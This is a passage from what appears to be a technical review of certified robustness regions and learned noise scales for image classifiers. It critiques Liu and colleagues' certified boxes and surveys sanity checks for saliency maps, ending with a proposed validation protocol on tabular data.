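5. If the proof still fails at the end, shrink the whole box by 1% at a time until it succeeds.

The last step multiplies all the half-widths by the same factor, so it doesn't change the pattern.

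The bounds in step 1 are the weak point, because computing the exact range of scores is generally intractable. One method passes an interval through the network layer by layer and discards the dependencies between neurons. Another replaces each ReLU with two parallel lines that enclose it, which tracks those dependencies but introduces approximation error.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tiny networks. With its weights set to 1, the first has a single hidden neuron and outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are equal and each can move by ε, the output ranges from 0 to 2ε. The interval method finds this range exactly, while the method with lines gives −ε to 2ε. The second network outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which has the same true range. The method with lines is exact for this network, while the interval method gives 0 to 4ε because it allows both neurons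 to be large at once. The full algorithm computes both bounds at every layer and keeps the tighter one.

A side of the box can be narrow either because the class changes nearby or because the bounds are loose. A wide side is unambiguous, because the network provably predicts the same class for every combination of changes inside the box.

When a problem has only two features, the boxes can be compared with the real boundaries in a plot. Liu and colleagues made this comparison around 20 points, using a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons trained on 9,000 points in 10 classes. The boxes came reasonably close to the boundaries, and some were much longer along one feature than the other. Images have too many features to plot this way, and the bounds get looser as networks grow.

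### Do robust models rely on fewer features?

Liu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three equally wide hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each design, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. They call the adversarially trained networks robust models.

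The table gives their averages over the test images. The first column of results is the half-width of the largest box with equal sides, and the second is the geometric mean of the half-widths when the sides can differ. The cosine columns measure how similar the boxes of different images are.

| Data and hidden layers | Training | Equal sides | Unequal sides | Ratio | Mean cosine | Lowest cosine |
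|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | Ordinary | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 | 0.955 | 0.230 |
| | Robust | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 | 0.996 | 0.916 |
| MNIST, 3 × 300 | Ordinary | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 | 0.977 | 0.504 |
| | Robust | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 | 0.996 | 0.910 |
| MNIST, 3 × 500 | Ordinary | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 1.13 | 0.987 | 0.637 |
| | Robust | 0.0436 | 0.1167 | 2.68 | 0.994 | 0.892 |
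| Fashion-MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | Ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 | 0.981 | 0.565 |
| | Robust | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 | 0.975 | 0.717 |
| SVHN, 3 × 1,024 | Ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 | 0.984 | 0.713 |
| | Robust | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 | 0.995 | 0.934 |

In every case, allowing unequal sides helps the robust model more. To see why, Liu and colleagues plotted the distribution of half-widths for one randomly chosen MNIST image. In the robust network with 300 neurons per layer, some pixels had half-widths of up to 0.4, four times the change allowed in training. The distributions for other networks and datasets also had long tails of pixels with large half-widths. They conclude that robust models tend to drop irrelevant features and rely on fewer features.

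For a linear classifier with weights w_i, the ratio in the table is the arithmetic mean of the |w_i| divided by their geometric mean. This is because, with margin m, the box with equal sides has half-width m/Σ|w_i|, while the box of largest volume has half-width m/(d|w_i|) in feature i. The ratio is 1 if all features have equal weight and grows as the weights become more uneven. With weights of 4 and 1, it is 1.25.

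By this measure, the ordinary MNIST networks look surprisingly even. Their ratios are 1.13 to 1.18, while a linear classifier with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution would have a ratio of about 1.5. The bounds probably explain some of this evenness. When they don't capture how hidden neurons depend on each other, they add up the sizes of a pixel's effects on many neurons without letting positive and negative effects cancel. Sums over hundreds of neurons tend to be similar for every pixel, even if the pixels' real effects on the answer differ a lot.

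The half-width with equal sides also depends on the width of the network. In the robust MNIST models, it falls from 0.069 to 0.044 when the layers grow from 100 to 500 neurons, although the training is the same and accuracy on clean images stays between 98% and 99%. The most likely cause is that the bounds are looser for the wider network.

The wide sides prove that a robust model can tolerate large changes in many pixels at once, but the narrow sides don't prove that an ordinary model relies on all of its pixels.

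Linear classifiers give an independent reason to expect the conclusion to be right. If an attacker can change every feature of a linear classifier by 0.1, the worst attack lowers the score by 0.1·Σ|w_i|. Adversarial training therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to drive weak weights to zero.

But the ordinary model didn't necessarily use every feature that the robust model dropped. Adversarial training penalises even the weights on MNIST's always-black pixels, which ordinary training leaves near their random starting values. Some of the dropped features therefore affected the ordinary model only when someone tampered with them.

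This can't be the whole explanation, since SVHN photographs have no constant border and yet have the highest ratios. But the SVHN boxes are extremely small. On a scale from −1 to 1, neighbouring brightness levels in a standard image file differ by 0.0078. The ordinary model's average half-width is 0.0072, so for a typical pixel the certificate doesn't cover even a one-level change. These boxes describe the network's response to changes far smaller than smoothing noise.

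Liu and colleagues' data support the claim that adversarial training makes tolerance more uneven between pixels. "Fewer features" is a reasonable interpretation, but they don't count how many features each model uses or test what happens when the tolerant pixels are missing.

### Are the robust models' maps easier to interpret?

Liu and colleagues also displayed the half-widths as maps. They trained an ordinary network and a robust one to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. The ordinary network's maps looked like noise. In the robust network's maps, the half-widths were small in the upper middle of the image, where a 7 has its horizontal stroke and a 1 has nothing, and large along the vertical stroke, which both digits share.

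A sensible classifier should produce this pattern, because ink in the horizontal stroke distinguishes the two digits. The pattern also illustrates why a tolerant pixel need not be part of the background. The vertical stroke is the most prominent part of both digits, but it doesn't help tell them apart.

The comparison between the two networks is less convincing because all the maps share one brightness scale. Brightness is 1 − 5a_i, so a half-width a_i of 0 appears white and anything from 0.2 upwards appears black. If these networks had half-widths like those of the ten-digit networks of the same size, the ordinary one would average about 0.035 and the robust one about 0.17. The ordinary map would then be pale grey with little contrast, while the robust map would use most of the range from white to black. Some of the difference in clarity could disappear if each map had its own scale.

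Using the same scale for both models makes it easy to see which one tolerates larger changes, but judging whether a pattern is present requires a separate scale for each, or a number. Liu and colleagues give further examples for 3 against 8 and 1 against 2, but they don't measure interpretability. They point out that Tsipras and colleagues had already seen a similar contrast in pictures of gradients, which looked cleaner for robust models. That earlier result makes the finding more believable, though it also rests on how pictures look.

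### How similar are the maps of different images?

The cosine similarities are actual measurements over whole test sets. For two images with half-widths a and b, the cosine is

Σ a_i b_i / (√(Σ a_i²) · √(Σ b_i²)).

The similarity between two boxes is 1 if one is an enlarged copy of the other. Liu and colleagues computed it for all pairs of test images and found averages above 0.95 for every network. They conclude that some pixels are more tolerant than others whatever the image, and that this shared pattern could serve as a general measure of each feature's robustness. It could also be a good starting point for computing the box for a new image.

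An average cosine of 0.98 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because half-widths are always positive. Two flat maps have a cosine of 1, and two unrelated maps whose half-widths varied by only 15% around their average would have a cosine of 0.98. Liu and colleagues use a baseline of 0.75, the expected cosine for random values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but those values vary by much more than 15%.

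Fashion-MNIST is the one exception in the table, with a slightly lower average cosine for the robust model (0.975) than for the ordinary model (0.981). The ordinary model's ratio of 1.05 suggests that its maps are close to flat. By the linear formula, its half-widths would vary by about a third, and even unrelated maps with so little variation would have a cosine of about 0.9. The robust model's maps are less flat, so they are less likely to reach a cosine of 0.975 by chance. The lower cosine therefore doesn't show that the robust model's patterns are less alike. Subtracting the average half-width from each map before comparing them would give a fairer test.

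The lowest cosines are better evidence that robust models have more consistent maps. Adversarial training raised the lowest value on all five designs, from 0.23 to 0.92 in the most extreme case. Flatness can't explain this on MNIST, where the robust models' higher ratios suggest their maps are more uneven. Ordinary networks evidently treat a few images very differently from the rest, which robust networks rarely do.

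Liu and colleagues also infer that the decision boundary faces in only a few directions, and in even fewer for robust models. The box can't establish this because, like diagonal noise, it depends only on the size of each weight, not its sign. With hundreds of pixels, an enormous number of boundary directions can give the same box shape.

UCAN's noise is lower at the centre of the image on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which also suggests a pattern shared between images. The datasets where researchers have found a shared pattern all have small images with the subject roughly centred, so the same pixels tend to matter each time. Larger photographs with objects in varying places may have no common pattern, as UCAN's ImageNet map suggests.

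### Tolerances learned only to explain a model

Hara and colleagues, and later Ikeno and Hara, also fit a box around an image, but to explain a prediction and not to certify it. The table compares their objective with the others:

| Method | What it rewards | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| UCAN, trained for volume | The average noise scale | Classification error, while the classifier adapts to the noise |
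| Hong and Hong | A smallest noise scale close to a target | Classification error and a penalty on mean shifts |
| ANCER | The volume of the ellipsoid and the size of the ball inside it | Lost confidence; no scale can fall below the best isotropic one |
| Liu and colleagues | The volume of the box | A proof that the class is constant inside it |
| Hara and colleagues | The sum of the box's widths | An approximate test that the class is constant, and a cap on each width |

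Because the test is approximate, the explanatory box can contain points where the classifier gives a different answer. A poor approximation can make a side of this box too wide, so that the feature looks less relevant than it is. A certified box can have the opposite error, because loose bounds can make its sides too narrow. If a feature has a wide side in both kinds of box, the certified box is the reason to trust that result.

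An explanation method can also drop the question of whether the class changes, and look for the largest noise that leaves the model's score nearly the same. One such objective is to minimise the average squared change in the score, minus 2λ·Σ log σ_i, where λ sets how strongly it rewards noise. For a linear classifier this gives

σ_i = √λ/|w_i|.

The ratios between the scales are the same as for the largest certified ellipsoid. The overall level depends on λ instead of the distance to the boundary, so an input close to the boundary gets as much noise as one far from it.

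For nonlinear classifiers, even the ratios can differ. Suppose a classifier returns class A when the score x₁ + x₂² is positive, and the input is (1, 0). Noise on the second feature can only raise the score, so it never takes a vote away from class A, and the certified region grows without limit as that noise increases. A method that tries to preserve the score would keep that noise small, because it changes the score a great deal. A reader would conclude from the large noise that the second feature is irrelevant, and from the small noise that it matters. Both patterns are correct, but a certificate only measures tolerance to changes that could make the class lose.

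## How can one check that the pattern describes the model?

UCAN's dataset-wide noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is lowest near the centre of the image, where the object usually is. But someone could draw a map like that by hand without a classifier, so its appearance can't show that it describes a classifier. Researchers had the same problem with feature-importance maps, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to a network's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several of these maps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no network, and found that some were strikingly similar to it. Several tests now avoid judging a map by eye, and most of them can also be applied to learned noise.

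### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency map after each layer. A map that hardly changes can't describe what the network learned. They also trained a network on randomly permuted labels until it fitted over 95% of the training set, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

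Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a coarse map computed from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers had random weights. Integrated Gradients, which multiplies gradients by pixel values, had a mixed result. The signs of its scores were scrambled almost at once, but their ranking by absolute size stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Noise scales have no sign, so only the comparison by absolute size applies to them.

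Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two problems with the weight test. A map of pure random noise scores very well, because no two draws resemble each other. And an accurate map should sometimes stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized, because if the lower layers ignore a pixel, the layers above can't use it.

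Both problems affect learned noise. The scales contain sampling error, so the right baseline is the agreement between two runs on the same trained network. If the scales have a rank correlation of 0.6 between those runs and 0.55 between the trained and randomised networks, the weights hardly affect them. If the second correlation were 0.1 instead, the weights would matter. On MNIST, the black border may rightly keep its high noise when only the upper layers are random, so it makes sense to compute the correlation separately for the remaining pixels.

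A fully randomised network can also give the same class to almost every noisy copy. All the scales then rise together and the map turns flat, which is a large but uninformative change. The network trained on permuted labels is a better comparison because it has learned to tell inputs apart. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) recommends several randomisation runs, and warns that even a clear change doesn't guarantee that the original map was correct.

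### Removing features and retraining

Another way to test a map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and see how much accuracy falls. But accuracy can also fall because images with missing pixels are unlike the ones the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the inputs in ImageNet photographs with a constant. A network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images still reached 63.5%, so most of the loss came from the images being unfamiliar.

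The remove-and-retrain test deletes the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains five new networks on the altered images. The more their accuracy falls, the better the map. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than deleting pixels at random. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did far better.

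For a learned matrix, one would delete the features with the smallest noise scales. Random deletion is not a sufficient baseline, because the test favours maps whose important pixels form a solid block. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted 90% of each image in a bird-species dataset. Retrained networks were 62% accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered, but 5% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle. Blurring importance maps can't add information about the model, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

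A centre-weighted noise map would benefit in the same way, so it has to do better than deleting a central block of the same size. A similar effect has appeared with InputIBA, a close relative of learned noise that learns how much of each pixel can be replaced by noise while preserving the prediction. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), InputIBA did well in remove-and-retrain on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps closed the gap.

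A more basic objection is that the retrained network is not the network the map was meant to explain. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses only one of two equally informative features. A map that correctly marks this feature fails the test, because the retrained network uses the other one instead. Remove-and-retrain is therefore better at showing where the data contain information than at showing what information a particular classifier uses.

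### Planting a known shortcut

An experimenter can check the map against a known right answer by planting a feature that reveals the class. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed all their birds against sky and all their dogs against bamboo. The network classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly with no animal present, and the importance maps emphasised the background. But Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these images can also do well from the animals alone, so a map that marked the animals wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

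Their solution is to weaken the original features. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image in one class. Any network that beats chance must be using the artefact. For near-perfect networks, an ideal map would put all its importance inside the altered region. When that region covered 40% of the image, a random map would have put 40% there, and SHAP, the best of five methods, put 69% there on average.

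This test also needs a control in which the artefact is present but useless. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The network trained on the first set clearly used the watermark. Its AUROC, a score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from 92 to 79 on images where the watermark was no longer correlated with the class.

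All five importance methods highlighted the watermark in all three networks, even the one that had never seen it in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether the watermark had been linked to the class during training explained at most 3%. Someone who examined only the first network would have thought the methods had succeeded.

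Low noise on a planted mark is likewise weak evidence unless the noise is clearly higher in a network for which the mark was useless. Learned noise may do better than the methods Clark and colleagues tested, since its scales don't depend on brightness for a linear classifier, but this still has to be tested on deep networks. The mark should also be well away from the object. If it covers part of a dog, even a network trained on the balanced set may need the mark's pixels to infer what is underneath.

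### Stability under small changes

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly raised or lowered each pixel value in 512 ImageNet photographs by 8 levels out of 255. The predicted classes stayed the same, but the saliency maps from before and after the change shared, on average, less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels. Deliberately chosen changes reduced the overlap further. Both maps may still have been accurate, as Ghorbani and colleagues point out, because the network's gradients can differ between the two images.

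Learned noise should be steadier than gradients under random changes to the image. A change of 8 levels is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixteenth of a noise scale of 0.5, so it should hardly affect averages over the noisy copies. If the learned pattern still changes a lot, the likely cause is sampling error, in which case a repeat run on the unaltered image would differ as much.

Randomized smoothing can also certify the map itself. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, mark the most important pixels on many noisy copies of the image and record the share of copies on which each pixel is marked. The Lipschitz argument behind the ordinary certificate shows that a perturbation of length ρ can lower Φ⁻¹ of one pixel's share by at most ρ/σ and raise another's by at most the same amount. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, a pixel marked on 80%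 of copies still ranks above every pixel marked on fewer than 74%. Counting the pixels that must keep their lead gives a lower bound on the overlap between the top pixels before and after any such perturbation. Averaging the importance scores without marking pixels gave guarantees too weak to be useful.

Levine and colleagues also attacked the maps of an adversarially trained MNIST network. The maps looked good but kept only 58.5% of their top pixels, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network. So the clearer maps that Liu and colleagues saw in robust models may not be more stable.

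Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. A pixel counts as certified if it is in the top K% on more than 75% of noisy copies, or outside it on more than 75%. With σ = 0.15, this holds for every perturbation shorter than 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.10. They tested 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each:

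- RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and LRP, which passes the class score back layer by layer, had the best overall results.
- The other four backpropagation methods certified almost no pixels when computed at the input.
- Two of those four, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, certified very well when computed at the last layer of convolutional networks. But these maps were almost constant grids. In a 2 × 2 arrangement of photographs from different classes, they picked out the right photograph no better than chance.
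- Raising the required share from 75% to 95% left nothing certified. With 100 copies this is unavoidable, since even a unanimous result can't establish a share above 95% at their confidence level of 99.9%.

To certify a learned noise map in this way, one would learn a new matrix for every noisy copy and mark the K% of features with the smallest scales. Based on ANCER's published times, learning 100 matrices would take about two minutes for a CIFAR-10 image and an hour for an ImageNet photograph.

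The stability test and the weight test are not much use without each other. A map that always favours the centre would be perfectly stable, and all its pixels would be certified, but it would fail the weight test. A random map would pass the weight test but fail the stability test.

### Controls for learned noise

Since gradient ascent produces the matrix, the first control is to repeat the ascent with different noise samples and different starting scales. ANCER always starts from equal scales, so repeating it from the same start could miss other solutions. It is better to compare the runs in pairs than to average them, because averaging would hide their disagreement when either of two features is enough for the model to predict the class.

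The next control is to change the objective and the cap, and to compare the order of the scales rather than their ratios, which depend on the objective even for a linear classifier. Features at the cap count as tied, and a higher cap may separate them.

Shuffling the scales between features tests whether their arrangement matters. It leaves the smallest scale and the geometric mean unchanged, so the certified radius and the proxy radius can change only through the gap. Take the linear classifier with weights 4 and 1 and a margin of 2:

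| Noise scales, feature 1 : feature 2 | Proxy radius |
|---|---|
| Learned, 1 : 4 | 0.71 |
| Equal, 1 : 1 | 0.49 |
| Shuffled, 4 : 1 | 0.25 |

The classifier has to be certified with fresh samples for each version of the noise. The test works best on classifiers trained with isotropic noise, like ANCER's. A classifier trained with its own learned noise, like UCAN's, may do badly with a shuffled version just because it wasn't trained on that version.

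On centred images, almost any sensible pattern would beat a shuffled one, so the learned pattern should also be compared with a centre-weighted one. Averaging the logarithms of the learned matrix's scales over all pixels at the same distance from the centre gives such a pattern. It keeps the geometric mean and the variation with distance from the centre, but removes all other detail. If the averaged pattern certifies as large a volume as the original, that other detail does not increase the certified volume.

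Applying the matrix to another model shows whether the pattern is specific to the first. The second model should differ in a known way, for example by having been trained to answer a different question about the same images, because two networks with the same training may share a pattern that correctly describes both. Each model may tolerate a different overall amount of noise, so the whole matrix needs to be rescaled by a single factor before the comparison. The matrices reflect a difference between the models if each model gets its largest region from its own matrix, but they may describe only the images if they work equally well on both models.

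### Which tests published matrices have had

In presenting ANCER, RANCER and UCAN, Eiras, Rumezhak, Hong and their colleagues report no weight randomisation, retraining or planted shortcuts. Their aim was to enlarge certificates, not to explain classifiers. A few of their experiments, and some on related methods, come close to one of the controls:

| Experiment | Closest control | What is missing |
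|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues certified every image with an average of ANCER's matrices | Matrix applied elsewhere | A second model, and an adjustment of the overall strength |
| Hong and colleagues tried learned and hand-drawn centre-weighted noise | Fixed centre-weighted pattern | Both patterns on the same finished classifier |
| Li moved hand-set noise to random features | Shuffling | A learned pattern, and a classifier not retrained for each version |
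| Liu and colleagues compared certified boxes for ordinary and robust networks | Another model | Noise, and a known difference in the features used |

### A complete protocol on a table

A table of numbers is a good place to start because training is fast and each column can have a clear role. The following design combines the label reassignment of Zhou and colleagues with the balanced control of Clark and colleagues:

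1. Take a table with two equally common classes and 20 numeric columns, and standardise each column. Flip the label on a random quarter of the rows. No classifier can now expect more than 75% accuracy from the original columns.
2. Add a column P that is always 1 or −1. In the shortcut version, P matches the new label on 95% of rows. In the balanced version it is a coin flip.
3. Train five networks on each version with isotropic noise of scale 0.25. The best classifier for the shortcut version follows P whenever P and the other columns disagree.
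4. Shuffle P between the test rows. Accuracy should fall from about 95% to about 50% for the shortcut networks and stay the same for the balanced ones. Discard any network that doesn't behave this way.
5. Choose 200 test rows that all the networks classify alike. For each network and row, maximise the proxy radius with a high cap and no lower limit on the scales. Repeat from five random starts, then with a second objective.
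6. Repeat step 5 on networks trained with permuted labels.
7. With fresh samples, certify each network using its own matrices, shuffled ones, and those from the other version.

Step 5 uses the same 200 rows for every network, so differences in the inputs can't explain a difference in the noise. The thresholds are best set in advance. For example, P's scale might have to be among the three smallest of the 21 on at least 90% of rows in the shortcut networks, and on no more than 20% in the balanced ones. By chance, it would be among the three smallest on 14% of rows.

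| Outcome | Conclusion about "small noise means the model relies on the feature" |
|---|---|
| P meets both thresholds in nearly all runs, and each network's own matrices certify the largest regions | Supported for this kind of table and network |
| P's noise is equally small in both versions | Refuted; the pattern follows the values in the column, not the network's use of them |
| P's noise is large in the shortcut networks | Refuted; the matrix misses a feature the network depends on |
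| Shuffled matrices certify equally large regions | Refuted; the arrangement of the scales doesn't matter to the network |
| Repeated runs disagree about P | Undecided until the optimisation is more reliable |

If the first outcome occurs, the natural next step is to test redundancy by adding exact copies of P as further columns. Repeating the protocol with 2, 5 and 10 of them would show how many copies it takes before the shortcut no longer shows in the matrix.
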